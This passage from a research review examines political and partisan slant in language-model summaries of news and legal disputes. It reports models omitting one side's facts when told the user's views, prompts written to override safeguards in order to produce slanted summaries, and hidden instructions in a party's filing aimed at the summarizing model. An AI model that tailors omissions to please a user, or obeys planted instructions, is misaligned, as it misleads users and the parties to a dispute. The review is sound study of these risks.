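### Default summaries compared with partisan ones

Researchers can also look for slant without rating publishers. For *When Neutral Summaries Are Not That Neutral*, Vijay, Priyanshu and KhudaBukhsh (2024) collected 20,344 news articles on abortion, guns, healthcare, immigration and LGBTQ+ rights. Four models, mostly small ones from 2023, summarized each article once with no political instruction, once from a pro-Democratic perspective and once from a pro-Republican one. The models readily produced partisan summaries on request, but the researchers mainly wanted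 to know which kind the default summaries resembled more.

They trained one classifier to tell default summaries from pro-Democratic ones and another to tell them from pro-Republican ones. A classifier does worse when two sets of texts are more alike, so they subtracted one accuracy from the other:

*P* = accuracy(Democratic or default?) − accuracy(Republican or default?)

A negative *P* means the default summaries were closer to the Democratic ones. *P* was negative for 18 of the 20 combinations of model and topic and averaged −2.8 percentage points. PaLM 2, a Google model, had the most extreme result, −9.5 points on guns. Vicuna was almost exactly neutral on average and leaned slightly Republican on guns and healthcare.

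These differences are small. When tested on summaries by the same model, the classifiers could tell default summaries from Democratic ones about 55% of the time and from Republican ones about 58% of the time, which is little better than guessing.

It is also unclear what *P* measures. The method never compares a summary with its article, so it cannot distinguish a model's Democratic slant from a faithful summary of an article that leans Democratic. *P* also depends on how the models play the two roles. A model that exaggerates the Republican role more than the Democratic one will appear to have a Democratic default even if its default summaries are balanced.

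One published example is more worrying than the averages. For an article about hoax reports of school shootings in New Mexico, the default summary contained an appeal for stricter gun laws in almost the same words as the pro-Democratic summary. Vijay and colleagues present this as a case of summarization becoming partisan. Even if the appeal came from the article, it appeared in the summary in the first person plural ("we must acknowledge") and without attribution.

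Zhang, Mao and Cambria (2025), in *A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models*, used somewhat newer models and a different comparison. They gave four models a centrist report on each of 1,018 political events and asked for a neutral summary. They then converted each summary into a list of numbers representing its meaning and calculated whether it was more similar to a left-leaning or a right-leaning report of the same event. Most summaries were about equally similar to both. Compared with the other models' summaries, those by Gemini 2.5 Flash were slightly closer to the right-leaning reports. Those by GPT-4o-mini were the closest to the left-leaning reports, but the average difference between these two models was only 0.005 on a similarity scale that goes up to 1. With about a thousand events, a difference can be statistically significant but far too small for a reader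 to notice.

### A separate summary for each side

PoliSum, Deas and McKeown's collection of mixed opinion passages, has a separate summary for each side, so using it doesn't require deciding what a neutral summary looks like. It covers 907 political issues from The Flip Side, a publication that collects passages by commentators on both sides and summarizes each side in a sentence. Each input is only about 1,300 tokens long, but the models had to identify which passages belonged to which side.

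The stronger models, GPT-4o and the larger Llama 3, took significantly more of their wording from passages on the side they were summarizing, whereas Mistral and two older models showed no significant difference. Six political science students rated 80 summaries from each of three models, along with the publication's own human-written summaries. They rated GPT-4o's highest, above the human ones, and the difference was largest for how well the source supported the reasons given. GPT-4o's summaries had more room for reasons, averaging 34 words to the human summaries' 18.

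Automatic scores gave contradictory results on which side's views the models summarized better, so a study that used only one score could have reported a slant in either direction. With most models, BERTScore and a similar measure were significantly higher for summaries of the left's view, while two measures of faithfulness, SummaC and AlignScore, were significantly higher for summaries of the right's. GPT-4o's summaries had an average AlignScore of 41 for the left and 52 for the right, but a BERTScore of 62.3 for the left and 61.6 for the right. Deas and McKeown suggest that the scores themselves may be biased, since all four rely on trained models.

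They also examined which passages the models drew on. All the models took the most wording from the first passage and generally less from each later one. GPT-4o and the largest Llama 3 showed this pattern least, but still more than the human writers. The models drew least on passages with either very few or very many emotionally charged words. If this holds for lawsuits, summaries may give less coverage to a party whose writing is too emotional or too dry.

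The effect of order seems to conflict with the results of FairNews. Huang and colleagues ran 195 tests of whether it mattered which leaning came first, and none was significant. The results probably differ because the two studies measured different things. Deas and McKeown traced the wording of each summary to individual passages, while FairNews measured the political leaning and tone of the whole summary. When several articles report the same event, a summary can take most of its sentences from the first one without much change in its overall leaning. Length can't explain the difference, because many inputs in FairNews were longer than PoliSum's. The builder and the owner disagree about the facts, so a summary of their dispute that drew mostly on the first passages could change what the reader learns. Their 8,000-word record is also longer than any input in FairNews.

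### Changes in tone and attempts at neutral wording

Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, measured how often a summary changes the framing of its source. They had four small or older models summarize 1,000 news interviews and 1,000 electronics reviews, then had GPT-4o-mini label every source and summary as positive, negative or neutral. The summary's label differed from its source's in 21.9% of cases on average. For the interviews, the rate was 22% to 26% in all four models. For the reviews, it was about 15% in three models and 34.5% in Phi-3-mini.

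"Framing" here means only the overall sentiment, which is much narrower than Entman's idea. Few of the changes reversed that sentiment. In the interviews, fewer than 1% of summaries turned a positive source negative or a negative one positive. Summaries far more often made a negative interview neutral (9% to 13%) or a neutral one negative (7% to 9%). In the reviews, the most common change was from positive to neutral.

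Some of these changes may be good summarizing. In one example, a customer praises a tablet, then complains about its storage and battery, and finally returns it. The label changed from neutral to negative because the summary gave most of its space to the complaints and the return. A shopper would probably want that emphasis. A summary can also change its source's framing completely without changing the label, as the two sentences about the extension show.

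Alessa and colleagues tested 18 remedies and found none that helped with every problem. For one Llama 3 model summarizing reviews, the best remedy made words with negative associations less likely. This reduced changes of label from 14.5% to 13.6%, but raised the share of summaries that clearly favoured the beginning of the source over the middle from 7% to 18%. Suppressing negative words would also be a poor way to summarize a lawsuit, because it would weaken the accusations and many of the answers to them.

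Wikipedia's neutrality policy gives models a more detailed definition. In *Seeing Like an AI*, Ashkinaze, Guan and colleagues (2024) tested whether models could apply it to wording. They asked three models to label 300 texts as biased or neutral, drawn from passages that Wikipedia editors had marked as biased and the editors' corrected versions. The best result was 64% correct, compared with 50% for guessing. Giving the models the full policy or ten worked examples made no significant difference.

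Given no examples, ChatGPT 3.5 labelled 83% of the texts biased, although only half were, while Mistral Medium too often labelled biased texts neutral. The models' explanations suggested that they relied on simple signs such as strongly subjective adjectives. But a sentence can be slanted without such adjectives, as in "The owner admits changing the locks", where "admits" implies wrongdoing.

GPT-4 did better when asked to rewrite biased passages. It removed 79% of the words that the editors had removed, but it also made many other changes. It added more than it cut, whereas the editors mostly cut. In a blind comparison, crowdworkers preferred GPT-4's versions, with 70% rating them more neutral. In a court summary, however, someone would have to check every added phrase against the record. The experiment covered only the part of the policy about language, so it does not show whether a model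 can give each view its due weight. All three models are several generations old, and newer ones may well do better.

### Why the studies disagree about the direction of slant

FairNews found more right-leaning than left-leaning content in most of its models' summaries, while Vijay and colleagues found a Democratic tilt in theirs. The Claude models' summaries of European Parliament debates kept more of what left-of-centre groups had said. Some of this disagreement may be real, since the studies used different models and texts, but much of it could come from how they measured slant.

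One weakness of the study is that it classifies articles by their publisher's political leaning rather than their content. A left-leaning newspaper may print a plain report of a court hearing, and a centrist one may print a slanted headline. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that AllSides' ratings don't capture how a publisher's slant varies by article and topic. If a summary leaves out half of a plain report from a left-leaning paper, the study counts that as a loss for the left, even though the summary omitted no left-wing argument.

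Classifiers add their own errors, which can depend on the topic. In another experiment, Zhang, Mao and Cambria had the same four models label news articles as left, centre or right. On elections, all four models erred more often by placing articles too far right, while on race and racism, three of the four erred more often by placing them too far left. If a researcher used such a model to measure slant in summaries, changing the mix of topics could reverse the result. FairNews used a purpose-built classifier trained on whole articles, but applied it to single sentences, which contain much less information.

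Studies that measure tone can also reach different conclusions from studies that measure selection. In the FairNews example with Giuliani, the share of neutral sentences rose from 38% in the sources to 44% in the summary, so the summary would have passed a test of tone. It would have failed a test of balance, though, because the left-leaning share fell from 33% to 11%. The summary reported Giuliani's complaints in detail but his opponents' position in a single sentence.

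Zhou and Tan (2023), in *Entity-Based Evaluation of Political Bias in Automatic Summarization*, tested for bias without using publisher labels. They took more than 240,000 news articles that mentioned either Donald Trump or Joe Biden, replaced one name with the other, and compared the summaries before and after. Of the four systems tested, the three that wrote their own sentences mentioned Trump less often than Biden in otherwise identical articles. These systems also tended to call Biden "Vice President" even in articles from 2021, when he was president, which suggests that they were drawing on associations from older news. Zhou and Tan explicitly do not conclude that the summaries were "anti-Trump", since being named less often can help or hurt a politician, depending on the story. The systems predate today's chatbots, but the same test works with any model.

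The same method would also work for lawsuits. A model's training data contains nothing about a private builder and his client, but it contains a great deal about banks, landlords and insurers. A researcher could take a dispute between two companies, call the claimant a bank and the defendant a charity in one version, and swap the labels in the other. Any consistent difference between the summaries would come from the labels, because the claims and answers would be the same in both versions.

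## Experiments on legal disputes and on summaries written for one side

Lawyers often want a summary that helps their client, and may say so in their request. Cho and colleagues tested how much this changes what a model writes. They had OpenAI's o1 and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B summarize 200 decisions of the Swiss Federal Supreme Court, half in criminal and half in private law. The models summarized each decision four times, once as a judge, once with no assigned role, and once as the lawyer for each side. Those lawyers were the prosecutor and defence attorney in criminal cases, and the attorneys for the plaintiff and respondent in private-law cases.

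With no role, the model only had to summarize the judgment. As a judge, it had to be impartial and set out the facts and then the legal arguments. As a prosecutor, it had to consider facts that pointed to innocence as well as guilt, as Swiss law requires of prosecutors. As an attorney, it had to list the legal arguments that would help its client, add supporting facts, and answer the other side's likely objections.

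### Omissions scored as bias

In a first test, o1 wrote three summaries of each decision in each role. Another model, o3-mini, compared them with legal experts' summaries of the same decisions on Swissblawg, a Swiss law blog. It listed the legal points in the blog's version that were missing from o1's, then gave a bias score from 0 (no bias) to 10.

The judge's summaries averaged 6.48. The average was 0.15 higher for the prosecutor, 0.48 higher for the defence attorney, 0.50 higher for the plaintiff's attorney and 0.57 higher for the respondent's attorney. All four differences were statistically significant, and repeated summaries in the same role got similar scores.

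The scores fall in the expected order, but an impartial summary should score near 0, not 6.48. The high score would make sense if any omission raises it, whichever side the omission hurts. A summary could then score high just because it left out points that the blog's author found interesting. The researchers also told o3-mini that each of o1's summaries was "tailored to support" a particular role, which may have made it more likely to report bias in the attorneys' versions. The half-point gap is therefore weak evidence of slant.

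### Which facts and arguments the summaries kept

For the main comparison, GPT-4o and a version of DeepSeek's R1 replaced o3-mini and checked which facts and legal reasoning from the full decision each summary kept. The researchers then calculated the favourability score described earlier, from the point of view of the defence in criminal cases and the plaintiff in private ones.

Summaries written in the role of an attorney contained fewer of the facts than those written as a judge or with no role, though they weren't shorter. In criminal cases, o1 averaged 670 words as a defence attorney and 337 with no role. Much of the extra text was probably argument that the court never made, since the model had to answer imagined objections. About 64% of the wording in o1's defence summaries matched the court's decision, compared with 81% with no role. The roles did not rank consistently on legal reasoning.

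The table shows the favourability scores for criminal cases. A positive number means the summaries kept a larger share of what helped the defence than of what hurt it.

| Summary | Facts, GPT-4o | Facts, DeepSeek | Reasoning, GPT-4o | Reasoning, DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No role | 0.047 | 0.048 | −0.044 | −0.061 |
| Judge | 0.026 | 0.030 | −0.071 | −0.097 |
| Prosecutor | 0.001 | 0.019 | −0.093 | −0.105 |
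| Defence attorney | 0.012 | 0.041 | −0.025 | −0.036 |
| Swissblawg | 0.012 | 0.041 | −0.037 | −0.062 |

The differences are small. If a decision contained 20 facts that helped the defence and 20 that hurt it, a score of 0.047 would mean that the summary kept about one more helpful fact than harmful ones. On facts, the defence attorney's summaries got the same two scores as the summaries for the blog, which had no client, and the summaries with no role favoured the defence slightly more. Cho and colleagues suggest that a model without a role may favour whoever is seeking relief or facing charges. But they scored each type of case from only one party's point of view, so they recommend testing this from both parties' points of view.

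The reasoning scores fit the expected pattern better because the defence attorney's summaries are the least unfavourable to the defence and the prosecutor's are the most. All the scores are negative, perhaps because the prosecution won 57% of these cases and a summary has to include the reasoning that decided the case.

In one published example, the Swiss authorities had deported a man and also sentenced him to prison. They announced the sentence in an official gazette, so he learned of it only years later. He asked for a new chance to object. The court refused, saying that a careful person would have made sure the decision reached him, but it conceded that the authorities could have told him to leave an address and that doing so would have been desirable. The blog quotes this concession. When given no role, both models leave it out of their summaries but include the criticism of the man.

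The scores were less clear in private cases. GPT-4o scored the summaries written with no role as favouring the plaintiff on facts (0.032), while DeepSeek scored them as favouring the respondent (−0.040). Both graders scored the summaries written as the plaintiff's attorney as slightly more favourable to the plaintiff on facts than those written as the respondent's attorney, by 0.016 for GPT-4o and 0.025 for DeepSeek.

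The study's three legally trained annotators saw a much stronger slant than the scores indicated. They read nine summaries of each of the ten decisions and judged whether each summary favoured the defence or the plaintiff. In the criminal cases, they rated all of o1's defence summaries as favourable to the defence, but fewer than 20% of its prosecutor summaries. Ratings in the private cases were more mixed, and the annotators agreed less (a kappa of 0.28, compared with 0.47 in criminal cases). Only five of the decisions were criminal, so the percentages come from very few summaries. Still, the contrast with the scores suggests that most of the slant came from emphasis, wording and added arguments rather than from the choice of facts.

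### Requested advocacy and settled facts

Cho and colleagues interpret their results as motivated reasoning, the tendency to read evidence in a way that supports the conclusion one wants. A simpler explanation for the attorney roles is that the model followed its instruction to argue for a client. A defence lawyer who asked for such a document would not have wanted a balanced one.

The prosecutor role is a better test because its instruction required the model to consider both sides. The prosecutor's summaries were less favourable to the defence than the judge's on all four measures in the table, which suggests that naming a role can affect a summary even when the instruction requires balance. But the gaps are only 0.008 to 0.025, often smaller than the variation between combinations of models.

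The source texts also limit what the experiment can show about live disputes. Cho and colleagues explain in a footnote that a Swiss judgment records only facts that the parties accept or that one of them has proved. If a court had decided the building dispute, it might have written that the builder dug deeper to correct his own measuring mistake. A summarizer could then report this as a fact without weighing the builder's claim against the owner's email. The judgments do describe some of the parties' legal arguments, and the researchers' instructions for extracting the reasoning covered both sides. But the published results don't separate these arguments from the court's own reasoning, so they don't show whether the summaries kept claims more often than the answers to them.

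### Insurance claims and domain names

*DRAssist* (Pawar, Apte and colleagues, 2025) describes a system meant to help a person decide a dispute. The system first turns the dispute into a structured summary with separate entries for the facts both parties accept, the points they disagree on, and each party's demands and arguments. Models then use the summary to assess which party has the stronger case.

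The researchers tested it on 104 Indian disputes about car insurance and 351 international disputes about internet domain names. In a domain-name dispute, a trademark owner typically complains that somebody else has registered a name too similar to the trademark. They began with 3,681 domain-name decisions from 2021 but dropped about nine out of ten because the person accused had never formally replied.

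Like the Swiss experiment, this one started from published decisions, in which an adjudicator had already selected and condensed the arguments. The decisions averaged about 2,300 words for insurance disputes and 3,400 for domain name disputes. The researchers removed the outcome before asking which party was stronger, but the description of the arguments could still reflect it. For example, a panel that found a defence unconvincing may have described it in a single sentence.

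Three models wrote a structured summary of each case: GPT-4o-mini and two small open models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. Each model sometimes missed important details and occasionally invented others, so GPT-4o-mini merged the three summaries into one that agreed with the majority. This should remove many inventions, but it might also remove a correct detail that only one model noticed, such as an email attached to a reply.

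The researchers had no human-written summaries to compare with, so they used a program to label each sentence of the decision by its function, such as stating a fact or presenting a party's argument, and compared the summaries with the labelled sentences. For arguments, the summaries scored 0.40 and 0.41 on single-word ROUGE and 0.62 and 0.64 on BERTScore in the two collections. Pawar and colleagues call this an approximate check, partly because the program mislabels some sentences. The check also combines both parties' arguments into one score, so if a summary omitted much of one party's case, the score would not show which party's.

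At least one error affected the comparison of the parties. In an insurance case, the summary listed the claim that the driver had a valid licence, and that the insurer knew about it, as one of the insurer's arguments. This was almost certainly the customer's argument. A model then rated it as a weak argument for the insurer and, partly because of this, wrongly chose the customer as the stronger party.

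The models also favoured complainants in the domain-name disputes. Complainants had won two thirds of these cases, but Mistral chose them as the winners in all but two of the 351. Even the best-performing combination of model and prompt, which used Llama 3, identified only 31% of the cases that the accused party had won. Pawar and colleagues do not settle on a cause. The summaries may have weakened the defence, or the models may have learned from their training data that trademark owners usually win. One could test these explanations by giving the same models the full arguments instead of summaries and checking whether the preference remains.

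### No test with both sides' full briefs

No published study seems to have given current models both parties' complete briefs in a contested case and checked whether the summary included the other side's answers to the claims it reported, though several come close.

*BRIEFME* (Woo, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) used about 3,700 briefs from the United States Supreme Court. The models summarized only one section of one party's brief at a time, by writing its heading, a persuasive sentence that states the section's argument. A model judge gave GPT-4o's headings an average of 4.3 out of 5 and the lawyers' headings 3.4, often because the lawyers' phrasing wasn't persuasive enough. This shows that models can condense a party's argument well in that party's favour. A neutral summary requires a different skill, and a model good at writing such headings might carry their tone into it.

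*Nyay-Darpan* (2025) summarizes Indian consumer disputes from the case file. Its template lists each party's evidence separately, which should make it harder to overlook one side's documents. The overview at the top is less balanced, because it covers the product, the complaint, the harm suffered and any earlier complaints but has only one entry for the other party's response. Fitting the owner's ten answers into such an entry would probably leave out most of her reasons.

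The American court files that Dou and colleagues used are the closest to a full record, because they contain dozens of documents from a real lawsuit. But when a file was too long for a model, the researchers cut text from the end of each document. This may not affect a checklist of dates and names, but it could remove the last answers in a defendant's filing. A test of how models summarize rebuttals would need to use complete filings.

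### Hints about the user's side

Users can reveal which side they are on without assigning a role. The owner might write "I'm the homeowner in this case" before pasting in the documents, or a chatbot might have a record from an earlier conversation that she is angry with her builder. Cho and colleagues warn that models could adapt their summaries to such hints, but they didn't test this.

In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on political commentary. They wrote 450 short, neutral news items, each containing evidence for both a left-leaning and a right-leaning position, and asked 13 models for an opinion of up to 200 words. Some prompts also included a description of the user's political group, a first-person statement of opinion, or both. Three model judges checked whether each response left out one side's facts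 or arguments while presenting the other's.

This happened in 9% of responses when the model was told nothing about the user, 20% when it was told the user's group, 28% when it was told the user's opinion, and 39% when it was told both. The news item was the same each time, so the information about the user must have caused the increase.

The two kinds of hint affected different models. Llama 3.3 70B, which Cho and colleagues also used, changed its position little in response to the user's group but a lot in response to a stated opinion. Kimi K2.5 changed its position a lot in response to the user's group, but moved slightly away from the opinions users stated. A test that used only one kind of hint could therefore miss a model's strong sensitivity to the other.

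A model has more freedom when asked for an opinion than when asked for a summary, so these percentages probably overstate the problem for summaries. The result still matters for lawyers, because a one-sided omission is hard to notice when the summary agrees with what the user already thinks. If an owner mentions which side she is on, the summary may leave out the builder's best points, leaving her unprepared for them at the hearing.

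The wording of a request can be a hint too. Asking for a summary of "the dispute about the unfinished extension" suggests that the owner is right, and replacing "unfinished" with "unpaid" suggests that the builder is. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) separates contested terms and slanted premises from information about the user, and tests all three across several countries and political issues. A similar test with neutral, builder-friendly and owner-friendly requests would be easy to run on a legal record.

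### The name of the author

Models can also respond to who they are told wrote a text. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (*Science Advances*, 2025), Germani and Spitale had four models write 4,800 short statements on 24 contested topics. The same models then rated how far they agreed with each statement, once with no author named and nine times with different authors named, producing 192,000 ratings. The named authors included "a person", people from three countries, and various language models. Most of these labels were false, so the researchers could compare ratings of identical text.

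When no author was named, average agreement was usually above 90%. It fell in all four models when the author was said to be a person from China. The drop was largest for the Chinese model DeepSeek Reasoner, at about 6 percentage points overall and 24 points on international relations. On that topic, Grok 2's agreement fell by 14 points and o3-mini's by less than 3. Saying the author was a language model rather than a person changed agreement by less than one point.

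Germani and Spitale think the models compare a statement with the views expected of its author. DeepSeek Reasoner's agreement with a statement supporting Taiwan's independence was 85% when the prompt attributed it to "a person" and 0% when the prompt attributed it to someone from China. The model's explanation was that the statement conflicted with China's official position. Grok 2's agreement with a statement in favour of public healthcare similarly fell from 95% to 0% when the prompt attributed it to an American.

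If this carries over to legal summaries, it could hurt the owner. Her best evidence is an email in which the builder, who is demanding extra payment, blames himself. Judges tend to find such statements more convincing because they go against the writer's interest, but a model that agrees less with statements that seem unlikely to come from their author might give the email less weight. This is speculation, since the experiment measured agreement and not what a summary keeps. Removing the names to avoid the effect isn't an option, because a summary of a dispute has to say which party made each claim.

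### Adding political bias and removing it

Panchagnula, Coburn and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Mitigation of Adversarial Political Bias in Large Language Models*, asked models for slanted summaries and then tried to correct them. The source texts were transcripts of 100 short videos from the floor of the US Congress, averaging 1,147 words each. Five small open models summarized each transcript in 100 words, with a neutral, liberal or conservative instruction. A larger model rated each summary's political neutrality from 1 to 5.

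With neutral instructions, the summaries averaged 4.24. The researchers report that the average fell to 2.14 with slanted instructions, although the scores they list for the five models average only about 1.7. The slanted summaries were also less accurate and less complete. For Llama 3 8B, the factual accuracy score fell from 4.9 to 1.9 and the coverage score from 4.0 to about 2.1. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters was somewhat more accurate with slanted instructions but still clearly biased.

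The researchers then tried stronger prompts written to override the models' safeguards, and the models refused only about 7% of the time. In the most successful remedy, the model wrote a summary, reviewed it for loaded language and partisan framing, and rewrote it using the review and the original transcript. Combined with an initial instruction to identify the arguments for and against the policy, this process raised neutrality to 4.56, slightly above the score for ordinary summaries.

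This is encouraging for cases in which the user's request causes the bias, but it is less informative about slanted sources. The model could go back to an unaltered transcript of the debate. If the bias comes from the builder's filing, going back to the filing may restore it. The score also rewards a neutral tone, which a summary can have even if it omits the owner's email. Using the same procedure on a lawsuit would require a review that looks for missing answers as well as loaded words.

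### Filings written for the summarizer

A party who expects a model to summarize the record can tailor his filings to it. The builder could put his main accusation at the beginning and end of his filing, repeat it in every section and keep it short enough for the model to copy. The owner could restate each of the builder's claims in the same sentence that answers it, so that the model can't easily separate the claim from the answer. Most of this is ordinary advocacy, since lawyers already write for judges who skim. A party could also include text addressed to the model instead of the judge, but that would be an attempt to manipulate the proceedings.

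The experiments described earlier measured some of the effects that such a party would exploit, including the extra weight many models give to certain parts of a long input. These effects vary between models, so a filing that suits one model may do badly with another, and a party often won't know which model the court or arbitrator uses.

Researchers don't seem to have published any experiment in which they rewrote a real filing to influence a summary and measured the effect on both parties' points. Panchagnula and colleagues come closest, but they put the slant in the user's instructions. Their results therefore don't show how often a model would follow instructions hidden in one party's document, or whether someone reviewing the finished summary would notice the effect. The opponent can read the filing and may notice hidden instructions. Unless she can also read the summary, she is less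 likely to notice that an otherwise ordinary filing has caused it to omit her answers.

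## How readers, parties and professional raters judge summaries

The parties to a dispute can spot omissions in a summary because they know their own cases best. If the owner could read the summary before the judge did, she would probably notice that her email was missing. But parties may misjudge whether a summary is fair, because people who care about a dispute tend to see bias against their own side even in accounts that others find balanced. Psychologists call this the hostile media effect.

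### The hostile media effect

In September 1982, Israeli troops moved into West Beirut, and Christian militiamen then massacred civilians in the refugee camps of Sabra and Shatila. Soon afterwards, Vallone, Ross and Lepper (1985), in *The Hostile Media Phenomenon*, showed 144 Stanford students the same six segments of American network news, 36 minutes in total, about the massacre and Israel's responsibility for it. Before watching, 68 had described themselves as generally pro-Israeli, 27 as pro-Arab and 49 as neutral or mixed. Their average answers were as follows.

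| Question | Pro-Israeli | Neutral | Pro-Arab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment of Israel (1 = biased against, 5 = fair, 9 = biased in favour) | 2.9 | 3.8 | 6.7 |
| Share of references to Israel that were favourable | 16% | 19% | 42% |
| Share of references to Israel that were unfavourable | 57% | 54% | 26% |
| Share of neutral viewers who would turn more negative towards Israel | 68% | 65% | 37% |

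Some of this disagreement comes from different standards. The pro-Israeli students held Israel responsible for 22% of the massacre on average and the pro-Arab students for 57%, so a programme that gave a figure in between would seem unfair to both. But the students also disagreed about what they had watched. Anyone with the tape could count the favourable references to Israel, yet one group's estimate was more than twice the other's. When Vallone and colleagues adjusted statistically for what the students thought the programmes contained, the two groups still differed on whether the programmes were fair, so different standards and different perceptions both seem to matter.

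In both partisan groups, students who rated their own knowledge of the conflict higher saw more bias against their side (correlations of 0.31 and 0.41). Vallone and colleagues suggest that well-informed viewers can think of more facts that a programme left out. But the study couldn't fully separate knowledge from emotional involvement, because students who rated themselves high on one usually rated themselves high on the other.

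The researchers had no independent measure of whether the coverage was fair, so the experiment doesn't show that it was. On every question, the neutral students' answers were closer to those of the pro-Israeli students, so the programmes may have leaned against Israel. The researchers caution against that conclusion because neutral students who knew as much as the typical partisan gave ratings about midway between the two sides.

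The effect does not always appear. After the 1980 election, but before the Beirut study, the same researchers asked supporters of Jimmy Carter and Ronald Reagan to rate particular articles about the election, and found no general tendency to see hostile bias. Few of those participants felt strongly about either candidate. Scores of later experiments and surveys have found the effect on other topics, typically among people with a strong interest in the issue, as a builder and an owner have when they are suing each other.

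### The parties as judges

Suppose a summary has a real tilt *t*, positive if it favours the builder and negative if it favours the owner. Each party sees it as tilted against them by an extra amount *d*, and objects if the tilt they see against themselves is greater than *c*. The builder then perceives *t* − *d* and the owner perceives *t* + *d*, which gives two results:

both object when |*t*| < *d* − *c*

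both accept when |*t*| ≤ *c* − *d*

In the Beirut study, the two partisan groups were 3.8 points apart, so *d* would be about 1.9 if both groups distorted equally. If people object once the tilt they see exceeds one point, both parties will object to any summary whose real tilt is below 0.9 points in either direction, including a perfectly balanced one. Under this model, an editor who hears complaints from both sides can rule out a very lopsided summary, since that would please one party, but a wide range of tilts remains possible.

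Acceptance by both parties is much stronger evidence. Both will accept a summary only if they are more tolerant than they are biased, and even then only if its real tilt is small. But the model leaves out several ways a poor summary could get past them both. The owner can object only to an omission she notices, and after reading a fluent page about ten exchanges, she may forget that her answer on the roof had a second part. A summarizer can also win agreement by being vague. Both parties could sign the sentence "The parties disagree about who should pay for the deeper foundations", but a judge would learn almost nothing from it.

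It therefore makes sense to ask the parties for specific corrections rather than an overall verdict. A complaint that the summary omits the email in which the builder blames his own measuring mistake is much easier to check than a complaint that the summary is hostile to the owner, and a strong grievance may even help the owner find the omission. The arbitrations that let parties comment on an AI summary could use this rule. Even then, the parties may complain about whoever decides which corrections to accept. Vallone and colleagues expected "even the most impartial mediators", including labour arbitrators, to be accused of bias.

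### Statements written for people who disagree

In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model could write a text that people with opposing views would all accept. More than 5,000 people in Britain took part. The system, called the Habermas Machine, is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that rational people would reach agreement if they could debate under ideal conditions.

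In a typical session, about five people discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each person privately wrote an opinion, averaging 65 words. A language model with 70 billion parameters then drafted 16 candidate statements for the group. A second, smaller model predicted how each participant would rank the candidates, and the system combined the predicted rankings as if they were votes. It repeated this to produce several winning statements, which the participants themselves ranked. They then wrote criticisms of the top-ranked statement, and the system used the criticisms to draft revised statements in the same way.

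To compare the system with people, the researchers recruited 75 groups of six and picked one member of each at random to act as mediator. The mediators got some training and could earn a bonus when the group preferred their statement. The groups preferred the system's statement to the human mediator's 56% of the time. The system's statements were longer (126 words on average, compared with 105), but people still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers corrected for length. The experiment had no round of criticism, so it compared only first drafts, and none of the mediators was a professional.

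The criticism round helped. In three other sets of groups, participants preferred the revised statement to the first one between 64% and 68% of the time. To check whether people simply like a text better after working on it, the researchers ran a further experiment in which participants wrote criticisms and then compared statements drafted with and without them. The groups gave higher rankings to the statements that used the criticisms. This suggests that a round of comments from the parties to a lawsuit could produce a summary they prefer, as well as catch errors.

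### Majority and minority views

A system that aims for approval could simply flatter the majority. To test for this, Tessler and colleagues converted the texts into numbers representing their meaning, drew a line for each question from a plain "no" to a plain "yes", and calculated where each opinion and each group statement fell on it. They then estimated how much weight a statement gave to the minority. In simplified form,

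position of statement = *w* × (minority position) + (1 − *w*) × (majority position)

On average, the minority made up 29% of a group. In the first statements, *w* was also 0.29, so the minority received its proportional share. In the revised statements, *w* rose to 0.36. The researchers think the first statements appealed to the majority, so the minority criticized them, and the revisions then moved towards the minority.

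This is encouraging, but *w* measures only a statement's position between yes and no. A statement could move the right distance towards the minority and still leave out the minority's best reason. In the building dispute, a summary that described the demand for $12,000 as "uncertain" would fall between the two parties' positions without mentioning the email.

The paper's evidence on fairness is mixed. Its abstract says that participants rated the machine's statements as more "unbiased" than those by human mediators. The researchers also asked 155 people who had not taken part to rate the statements. These raters found the machine's statements clearer, more informative and less likely to reflect the writer's personal opinion. But they rated the machine and the human mediators about the same on whether a statement summarized the opinions fairly and whether it included the minority view.

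The Habermas Machine is a mediator that looks for a statement everyone can endorse, whereas a judge needs a summary that shows exactly where the parties disagree. Asked for common ground in a building dispute, the machine might write that the builder and the owner both want the extension finished safely. Tessler and colleagues also acknowledge that the system doesn't check facts, so a false claim in an opinion can end up in the group's statement. This matters more in a dispute about who ordered the foundations than in a debate about the voting age.

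Later commentary focuses on what such a system adds to democracy. *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, calls the findings statistically sound but argues that AI should strengthen the human relationships in deliberation. Tessler and colleagues concede that people who never meet miss non-verbal cues and the chance to get to know each other. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, a later essay, notes that despite much speculation and many demonstrations, researchers have done relatively little to measure whether language models help people deliberate.

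The model behind the Habermas Machine is also old, since the experiments took place in 2023. It was specially trained, and it did better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger and newer model that was only given instructions. Today's models are far more capable, so that result may no longer hold.

### Journalists' ratings of AI answers

Professional raters don't represent any party to the dispute and can apply written criteria. One of the largest such studies on news is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries rated 2,709 answers from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, without knowing which assistant had written each one. Each broadcaster asked the same 30 questions about the news, such as "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?", and told the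 assistants to use that broadcaster's reporting where possible.

The journalists checked five things:

- whether the facts and direct quotations were accurate
- whether the cited sources supported the claims
- whether the answer separated opinion from fact
- whether it added value judgements that seemed to come from the broadcaster
- whether it gave enough context and perspectives for a non-expert to understand the issue

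They rated each as having no issues, some issues or significant issues. For accuracy, "significant" meant that an error could materially mislead the reader.

Overall, 45% of the answers had at least one significant problem, and 81% had at least a minor one. About 20% had a significant accuracy problem, with similar rates for all four assistants. The table shows the shares with other significant problems, some calculated from the published counts.

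| Assistant | Any significant problem | Sources | Opinion given as fact | Missing context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 8% | 10% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 6% | 23% |
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 6% | 13% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 6% | 10% |
| All four | 45% | 31% | 6% | 14% |

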